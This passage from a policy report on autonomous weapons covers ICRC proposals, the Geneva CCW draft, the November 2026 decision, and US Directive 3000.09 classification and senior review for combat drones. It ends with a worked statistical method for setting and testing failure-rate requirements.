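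Reviewers can assess an ordinary bomb largely from its physical properties, such as its blast radius and how far it tends to fall from the aiming point, but for image-recognition software they depend on test records. The ICRC says reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain what an autonomous weapon will do. A lawyer who receives only the 94 per cent figure cannot complete the fourth step.

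Retraining a weapon's software can make a new legal review necessary. Suppose the supplier retrains the software on winter images. It now finds 97 per cent of launchers, which improves the headline score, but it mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers instead of 2. The facts behind the legal opinion are then out of date, even though the airframe, the warhead and the product name haven't changed. The ICRC holds that states must carry out a new review when a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, and that machine learning can cause such a change. A fix to the landing software wouldn't normally need a new review. To tell which updates do, somebody has to rerun the relevant tests.

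### What the Red Cross wants to ban and limit

The ICRC thinks reviews are essential but not enough on their own, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. It wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also ban those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes. Forces could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only with a person able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

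The second ban, proposed in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would prohibit weapons that people trigger, or whose target profile represents people. An uncrewed jet that selects enemy fighter aircraft on its own could probably pass, because the paper lists tanks as permitted targets even though they have crews, and fighter aircraft have crews too. Asaro and Heyns are troubled by a machine choosing to kill the enemy pilot, and the ban would not prevent this, though it would forbid the same jet from selecting soldiers on the ground.

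The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because the ICRC does not say how predictable a weapon must be. It says that a weapon which learns and changes after activation would probably be unlawful already. Engineers can easily rule out such changes by freezing the software before a flight and checking it afterwards. But the ICRC is also sceptical of complex swarms whose behaviour testers can describe only as a range of probabilities. Test results for learned software are nearly always probabilities, and so are the figures for where artillery shells land. If the ICRC's objection covered every weapon whose behaviour can be described only in probabilities, it would rule out using Helsing's Centaur to control an autonomous weapon, however well it did in trials. A more workable standard would be whether testers can put a reliable upper limit on the errors that matter in the conditions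 of use.

Under these proposals, testers of a combat aircraft would have to show that it stays within its time and area limits, attacks only permitted objects, and obeys an order to stop. If jamming blocks the order, the aircraft would need a tested way to make itself harmless.

### The Geneva draft

States negotiate mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

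The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from December of that year, would ask the following of a jet that selects its own targets:

- a legal review before the state adopts it, and another after any change with a significant effect on how it identifies, selects and engages targets;
- testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations;
- training, so that commanders and operators understand what it can and cannot do;
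- limits on its targets, area, flight time and number of attacks;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person, including through learning in flight;
- a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism by which it deactivates or destroys itself;
- an internal process for investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

Most of these items set out what states "should" do. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that the provisions on reviews and testing should become legal rules and pointed out that reviews are already compulsory for parties to Additional Protocol I.

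By July 2026 the draft was more demanding, calling for testing in realistic and variable environments and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability, design or development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

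The four properties would have helped testers more than anything else the experts cut. Evaluators could have asked a programme for evidence on each one, although states would still have had to agree how to measure explainability. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described what remained as a range of measures across a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances. Testers can work with that requirement, but it is loose enough that a programme could do very little testing and still claim to meet it.

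The wording on legal reviews may have become firmer. In a United Nations transcript of the last day of talks, Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". She added that each state should carry out reviews according to its own obligations, and that the wording created no new obligations for states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye.

### The November 2026 decision

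The experts' report went to a CCW review conference in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on limits. Support for negotiating had grown from over 40 states to over 70 during a week of talks in March, according to the peace organisation WILPF, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 by September, including a majority of the convention's members.

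On 21 November the conference agreed to start work on an international instrument over the next two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, while the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the agreement gives programme offices no new duties. Because of the consensus rule, any state that opposes a treaty now can still block one in 2028.

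The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). American delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard of control would hold back their forces against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. In March 2026 they rejected the phrase "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The wording would affect testing, because evaluators can measure whether an operator is able to stop a jet within five seconds but can learn little from a flight test about good faith, which is a state of mind.

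The American case has some merit. A system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, while a drone circling over a town often does, so one rule for both would be clumsy. But the draft already allowed for that difference by asking for "context-appropriate" judgement and control. In their essay, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani also doubt that a flexible standard would last through a long war. They cite reports that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target that Lavender produced.

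Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how. At the same meeting, Britain and China welcomed the experts' report and supported a new mandate, but neither called for a treaty.

### UN votes and voluntary commitments

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations that followed in New York in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument. These resolutions are not binding,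 and they would not require states to test combat aircraft. They matter because the Assembly could start treaty talks itself if the talks in Geneva fail, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, which suggests that states with autonomous weapons might stay out of a treaty restricting them.

The most detailed voluntary commitment on testing is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers all military AI, including decision aids like Gospel. A state that followed it would define a combat aircraft's uses explicitly, test the aircraft rigorously within those uses throughout its life, and keep documentation that its own defence staff can audit. Senior officials would oversee the aircraft,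 and operators would be able to disengage or deactivate it. If the software keeps learning, the state would also check that the safety features had not got worse.

These are good engineering practices, and they closely resemble what Directive 3000.09 already requires, so the Pentagon had to change little to endorse them. The declaration sets no pass mark for tests and gives nobody outside a government the right to see the results. It is most useful to legislators in countries that endorsed it, who can use it as a checklist and ask their defence ministry for the audit trail.

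A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, signed principles that encourage risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI* (Tsagas, 2026) notes that the United States and China did not sign. REAIM therefore currently places no requirements on the American jets. In September 2025, an expert commission that advises the summits had recommended that human responsibility extend from design and testing through to oversight in use. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* compares such advice to "screaming into the void", given the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy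 for adopting AI faster.

### Would a treaty work?

Critics doubt that anyone could verify a ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at an uncrewed jet whether its software is allowed to choose targets, and a state could install the banned software just before a war. Governments are also unlikely to let foreigners inspect their code. Türkiye stated in Geneva that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

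Supporters can reply that most of the law of war works without inspections. The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which has no inspection system and which states adopted before such weapons spread. But the use of a blinding laser is easier to detect, because soldiers' injuries are evidence of it, than whether a pilot or a program chose to attack an aircraft, which the wreckage does not show. The attacking aircraft's onboard logs could show this, and a treaty could require states to keep them for investigations, but it would still have to rely on each state to investigate itself honestly.

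In den Bosch explained on the last day of the September talks that the agreed description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes weapons limited to a specific group of targets that people have identified. By that definition, the jet with three settings described earlier would apparently count as an autonomous weapon even on its semi-autonomous setting, because it could also choose targets for itself. The broad definition closes an obvious loophole, but it leaves open whether a jet is "capable" of something it could do only after a software update.

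Decision aids remain outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), describes three options: include them in those talks, start a separate process, or do nothing specific. Leaving them out keeps the talks manageable, but a treaty could then forbid a drone from selecting people by itself while allowing software to rank thousands of people for hurried human approval.

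Another objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that rival states would not sign it. Tsagas describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would be safer if all held back but fears being the only one that does. The ICRC's main precedent, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, supports both sides. Most states joined it even though the United States, Russia and China did not. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia, and states that border a hostile power might treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way.

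The fear of rivals is a stronger argument against bans than against testing. Thorough testing takes time and money, but it shows an air force whether its jets will shoot down its own pilots, which is useful to know even if no other country tests its jets.

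## Classifying a system and obtaining approval under the US directive

While states negotiate in Geneva, the United States applies its own policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not ban any weapon.

The directive requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not include manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous jet into a block of airspace, knowing what it will attack there, could meet the standard without approving any of its shots. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cited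 the directive for the claim that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such rule, and War on the Rocks complains that officials and think tanks often cite it as if it did.

### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive covers armed aircraft, vehicles and vessels with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and guided munitions that can select targets. It applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance or anything that is not a weapon system.

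A CCA that carries only cameras is therefore outside the directive, but comes under it once the Air Force adds missiles. Critics say early armed drones escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. In its analysis of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch accepts that the newer rules on modified weapons could be read as a response to that criticism. It also notes that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and so does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

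Every weapon within the scope needs testing and a legal review. The senior review comes on top of these, and four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and that select only "materiel" targets;
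- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by selecting only materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would probably include a jammer aimed at a radar.

A programme that relies on an exemption from senior review should record its reasons before formal development and again before fielding. An evaluator should ask for that record first, because it shows which of the system's modes officials considered when they decided the exemption applied.

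### A CCA in four modes

Suppose the Air Force wants a CCA with air-to-air missiles to have four modes. The table classifies each one as if it were the jet's only mode.

| Mode | Category | Senior review? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot picks each target | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether the pilot really chooses |
| The pilot names a particular flight of enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No | What happens if the flight splits up |
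| The pilot allows attacks on any aircraft of a given type in an area | Autonomous, even if the pilot can cancel | Yes | Whether the Air Force could call it self-defence |
| The CCA intercepts missiles fired at its crewed leader | Operator-supervised, if the pilot can stop it in time | Probably not | Whether the pilot has enough time |

The CCA remains semi-autonomous as long as the pilot chooses each aircraft to attack. The software may still find and track enemy aircraft, point them out to the pilot, rank the ones the pilot has chosen, time the shot and guide the missile.

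When the pilot names a flight as the target, the CCA is also clearly semi-autonomous at first, because the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group. Classification is harder if the flight splits up. Suppose the pilot names four fighters, which split into pairs, and one pair joins six other jets of the same type. If the CCA has tracked that pair throughout, it is still attacking the pilot's targets. If it loses track and then picks two of the eight jets at random, the chance that both belong to the named flight is 1 in 28, and the software has in effect chosen the targets.

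The directive requires a weapon to stop, or get more input from the operator, when it cannot complete an attack within limits that match the operator's intentions. It does not specify how closely the weapon must keep track of a group of targets. The Air Force could apply the requirement by making the CCA drop any target it loses track of until the pilot names it again.

The CCA is autonomous if it may attack any aircraft of a given type, because the directive states that a model of aircraft is not a specific target group. Adding a cancel button would make the CCA operator-supervised, but it would still need both senior reviews because it seeks out enemy aircraft and the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

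The Air Force might try to describe this mode as defence of the CCA itself. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn argued that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. The directive's wording makes this argument too easy, because it limits the exemption for crewed platforms to local defence against sudden or massed attacks but sets neither limit for uncrewed ones. Still, a standing permission to attack every fighter of one type across a large area fits poorly with any normal meaning of defence.

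The meaning of "materiel" is also unclear, because the directive relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary to define it and does not address targets with people inside. In ordinary military usage, materiel means equipment, which includes a fighter even when someone is flying it. Kallenborn raised the same doubt about tanks. If crewed aircraft count as materiel, a supervised CCA could select and kill enemy pilots in its own defence without any senior review. If they don't, the exemption covers only targets such as missiles and drones. The broader reading is consistent with the ICRC's treatment of tanks as objects that happen to have crews. Under either reading, a programme's written record should state whether there may be people inside the targets.

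An incoming missile has nobody on board, so it is materiel on either reading. The crewed leader has a person on board, and the 2023 directive allows a networked weapon to defend such a platform from elsewhere. The missile-defence mode therefore looks exempt from senior review if the pilot supervises it, but that may be difficult. If a missile is detected 20 kilometres away and closing at 1 kilometre per second, the pilot has 20 seconds to supervise the mode while also trying to dodge the missile. If the pilot can only switch the mode off before the fight, the CCA is hardly operator-supervised and should go to senior review.

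The same question arises when the link to the operator breaks. Breaking Defense interprets the networked-defence wording as allowing a weapon to fire after its remote supervisor has lost contact. That could save lives in a missile attack that begins with jamming, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. However, the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that an operator can intervene, even after a failure. A weapon probably doesn't meet this definition if its designers expect it to lose contact with its only supervisor regularly. The exemption is also for intercepting attacks, so it doesn't clearly allow the CCA to shoot down the aircraft that launched the missile.

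The directive requires senior approval for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a CCA with all four modes would need it even if pilots almost never let the jet attack by aircraft type. If the Air Force left that mode out, the other three would probably be exempt together. The directive's wording leaves some doubt, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode, and intercepting missiles is an autonomous mode. A programme office in this position can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of Pentagon staff, whether the jet needs a review.

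The classification depends on how officials intend to use the jet so, like the Altius, a CCA could count as semi-autonomous even if it can attack on its own. An evaluator should find out whether the mode for attacking any aircraft of a given type is absent from the CCA's software, locked, or merely forbidden. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions, but in wartime they could break a rule in a manual much more easily than they could add a missing function.

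### A drone that locks on after launch

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds three enemy armoured vehicles in open country, and an operator launches an attack drone towards them. The drone switches on its camera near their expected position and homes in on the first armoured vehicle it recognises, without the operator ever seeing the picture.

The directive may still class the drone as semi-autonomous, even though it looks autonomous. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that lock on after launch, provided the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's view are ones the operator selected. The three vehicles are a specific target group, but a general category such as "any armoured vehicle" is not.

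A delay after the last sighting can move the same drone from one category to the other. If the vehicles can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, after two minutes they are somewhere within 1 kilometre of where they were last seen, an area of about 3 square kilometres, and the drone will probably find the ones the operator chose. After 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The drone is then searching for a type of vehicle and should count as autonomous.

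Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on one of them.

The directive sets neither a maximum delay nor a minimum probability, so the programme has to write its own rule. For example, the seeker might stay off if more than five minutes have passed since the last sighting. Testers can measure how often the drone finds the wrong vehicle under that rule. The same question applies to a CCA's missiles if they lock on after launch, even when the pilot picks every target.

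Real cases are hard to classify from outside because the US definition depends on what the operators selected, which outsiders may not know. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose target groups on their screens, and the drones could then prioritise targets and strike after losing the signal. They would probably count as semi-autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link. Some analysts concluded that these drones were autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. An investigator would have to know what the operators had selected before launch to settle the question.

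### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve the system at each review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the review before fielding.

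For the largest programmes, formal development begins at the Milestone B decision point. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review, when early work to reduce technical risk ends. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work before that point. Breaking Defense described the CCA programme as being at that stage at the time. A service can therefore build and fly an experimental autonomous weapon before senior officials review it. But it can't avoid the later review before fielding by calling the weapon a prototype, because fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, however it was bought.

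Before formal development, the three officials verify that:

1. the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, given how the force plans to use the weapon;
2. the weapon will complete attacks within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get more input from an operator;
3. the design and the planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
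4. the design, including its safety features and its protection against tampering and hacking, minimises the likelihood and consequences of failure;
5. there are plans for realistic testing, to a standard that reflects how much harm an unintended engagement could do;
6. there are plans to follow the Pentagon's AI principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable;
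7. lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, they verify that:

1. demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training let people exercise appropriate judgment and obey the law of war;
2. the protections against failure, tampering and hacking are working parts of the system, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures;
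3. tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
4. operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon can and cannot do;
5. trained operators can readily understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch functions on and off;
6. the use of AI will be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles;
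7. lawyers have completed the final legal review.

The earlier review relies mostly on designs and plans, while the fielding review relies much more on demonstrations. Two important checks on the development list, the limits on time and area and the risks to non-targets, have no separate entry on the fielding list. The directive's general testing rules do require confidence that a weapon stays within its limits. But an official who used only the fielding list could approve a CCA without asking how often it left its assigned airspace or mistook an airliner for a target in tests.

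The lists also set no passing standards. Tests must "assess" reliability, and the officials decide whether the result is good enough. The directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on them.

Compliance with the AI principles may be the hardest item to verify. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey, published on 14 October, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. For an autonomous weapon under senior review, that would also be a problem for the second item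 on the fielding list. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included software for surveillance and decision-making. Even so, senior officials should ask for evidence of compliance rather than accept a programme's assurance.

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the Air Force replaced the mission software on an approved autonomous CCA with a rival company's product, the algorithms would change. The aircraft would need two new reviews if the difference were "substantial" and went beyond the approved scope. The directive doesn't define "substantial", but a completely different program for selecting targets should surely qualify.

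### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch calls this a significant loophole.

The waiver applies only to the senior reviews, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review stay in force. A law passed for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. But a waiver removes the stage at which officials from outside the programme look at all the evidence together. It is also most likely when an autonomous mode is most tempting, such as in a war where jamming keeps cutting the links between pilots and their drones.

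### The review in practice

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived it. The first explanation is plausible because the exemptions cover the guided missiles that American forces already used, as well as defensive systems such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which can choose their own targets when many missiles arrive at once.

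The Pentagon has since stopped discussing its reviews of specific weapons. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process under the updated directive, but suggested that the details were classified. A month later, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The department was still largely unforthcoming about specific weapons in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. According to Just Security, there were no known reports that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no known official statement that it had not.

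Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any weapon has passed the review, failed it or received a waiver. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide what a particular weapon can do, but it could publish the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers without telling an enemy much. Someone with the right clearance can still check an individual programme. A weapon covered by the directive should have a written record that it is exempt from the review, the senior approvals for its current stage, an earlier approval that covers it, or a waiver. The CCA should have a record of an exemption, since the Air Force describes it as semi-autonomous.

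### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update to the directive in June, also sets the wider policy that the new version has to fit. It calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It also requires that suppliers be unable to disable the AI that forces depend on.

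The 90-day deadline was 3 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying The Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon had not released the revised directive by late September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. If so, the defence committees in Congress should know, because the law requires the department to tell them of any change to the directive within 30 days. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the one to use when checking a programme.

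The memorandum also orders yearly reviews of the directive. Pentagon rules require directives to be updated or cancelled only once every ten years, and the 2012 version lasted until 2023. Developing a combat aircraft takes several years, so a CCA could pass its development review under one version and reach its fielding review under another. Programmes will need to record which version each approval used and check what has changed since.

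### What the new version should change

People who want very different things from the directive agree that it needs revising. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", Military Times reported. She was responding to a request to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, from $225 million to about $55 billion. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited growing capabilities, what adversaries can do and lessons from the war with Iran, and said the rules should allow for different levels of risk.

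Michael's views matter especially because his office is one of the three that approve a weapon before formal development. The directive already exempts some weapons it treats as less risky, but the distinction is crude. A version with more levels could let a CCA intercept missiles after a light review and require stronger evidence before it attacks crewed aircraft. It could also be used to move more weapons into the light category, so a legislator should check which weapons would change level.

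CSIS argues that targeting software should be treated as a weapon system because the existing definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If a program assigns targets to a hundred drones, the decision that the directive is supposed to control is made in the program, and the drones only carry it out. A review of each drone alone could miss that decision.

The change would suit the CCA's mission software, which is bought separately. Reviewers could examine that software on its own, though they would still have to test it on each jet. The change would do less about decision aids such as Lavender, because a program that only recommends targets for a person to approve would still fall outside the definition, even if the person approved them in a hurry.

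Just Security favors keeping the definitions and making them more precise. It asks the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. This is the most useful proposal for anyone who has to classify a weapon, because it would settle the cases of the split flight and the scattered tanks. The Pentagon could publish worked examples and revise them every year.

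Human Rights Watch thinks the directive's whole approach is too permissive. The directive still allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve, and a waiver can remove even that step. Human Rights Watch would ban those weapons, along with any that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It also criticises several changes made in 2023. One changed the definition of "unintended engagement" from force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out indirect harm to civilians, such as damage to infrastructure they depend on. A Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the term. The full definition addresses much of the objection because it also includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and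 the commander's intent.

Another complaint is that the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust, where the 2012 text said "ensure". The new wording is weaker but more accurate, because testing can never guarantee that a weapon won't fail. Its main weakness is that the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, sees danger in the speed of the directive's rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead autonomous weapons to kill American troops, allies or civilians. Such an incident could persuade an ally to stop American forces from using its bases or airspace, and an enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This military reason for testing weapons against deliberate deception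 should appeal even to officials who care mainly about winning. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June about issues including friendly fire, civilian harm and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, and that the text was written to adapt to new technology. He would rather Congress put the central role of human decisions into law, and a Senate defence bill would partly do this by writing parts of the directive into statute. His trust in the armed forces is reasonable for faults that endanger their own crews, but less convincing for errors that harm civilians, because a commander faces much milder consequences for those than for losing a jet.

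## Setting test requirements and judging how much evidence is enough

Directive 3000.09 requires programmes to minimise unintended engagements, but testers cannot plan a trial for this until someone turns "minimise" into a requirement that a weapon can pass or fail.

### From a norm to a requirement

A testable requirement specifies the harm, the conditions of use, the measure, the threshold and the confidence level. One example is a requirement for the CCA mode in which the pilot allows attacks on any aircraft of a given type in an area. The figures are hypothetical.

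1. Harm: the jet attacks a friendly aircraft. Airliners need a requirement of their own, because a good average could hide a bad result for them.
2. Conditions of use: a defined block of airspace, by day and night and in any weather, while the enemy jams radio links and uses decoys.
3. Measure: the share of encounters with friendly aircraft in which the software commits to an attack.
4. Threshold: fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.
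5. Confidence level: 95 per cent, which means that a jet that misses the threshold has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test.

A jet that never fired would meet this requirement, but under the Department of Defense directive a weapon is also expected to do its job. The programme therefore needs a second requirement, for example that the jet attacks at least 80 per cent of the enemy fighters it has permission to attack. Testers have to measure performance against both requirements at the same software setting. Otherwise a supplier could take its safety figure from a cautious setting and its combat figure from an aggressive one.

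The number of errors that a threshold of 1 in 1,000 allows depends on how often the situation arises. At that rate, 100 jets that each met five friendly aircraft a day would attack a friendly aircraft every two days on average. Applying Simpson and Müller's standard would mean comparing this with the record of human crews in the same airspace. The directive gives no number, so each programme has to justify its own.

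### How many trials it takes

Suppose the jet wrongly attacks in a fraction p of encounters. Its chance of getting through one encounter without a failure is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants n to be large enough that a jet exactly at the threshold would have a clean record no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

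n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate. Sixty trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the jet fails less than about 1 time in 20.

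Allowing one failure raises the middle figure from 2,995 to about 4,740, because a jet can then pass with either no failures or one. The programme should decide before the test how many failures it will tolerate. If a team plans 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,740 only after one failure, a jet exactly at the threshold would pass nearly 8 per cent of the time, instead of 5.

A test with the minimum number of trials can also reject weapons that meet the requirement. A jet that fails once in 2,000 encounters has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer to the supplier but costs more.

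Test flights alone cannot provide as many encounters as rare harms require. At ten encounters per flight, the middle row of the table would take 300 flights and the bottom row about 3,000.

### Why combat breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble those of use, and that the software stays the same.

Ten encounters on one flight share the same weather, sun angle and sensor, so they provide less evidence than ten separate flights would. A rough correction is to divide the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters per flight and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With ten encounters per flight and a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 encounters count as only about 810 independent ones. With no failures, they support a failure rate below about 1 in 270, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent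 encounters would support. Correlated failures also do more harm in combat, because every jet in a formation may carry the same software and a scene that causes an error in one could cause it in all of them.

The second assumption fails because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. A decoy pattern might turn up by chance in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and always fool the software. An enemy who discovers it can use it every time. The failure rate then depends on what the enemy knows, so no number of ordinary trials can measure it.

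If a supplier corrects a fault after trial 2,000, the result is a new program. Strictly, the count of trials starts again unless engineers can show that the change could not have affected the earlier results.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

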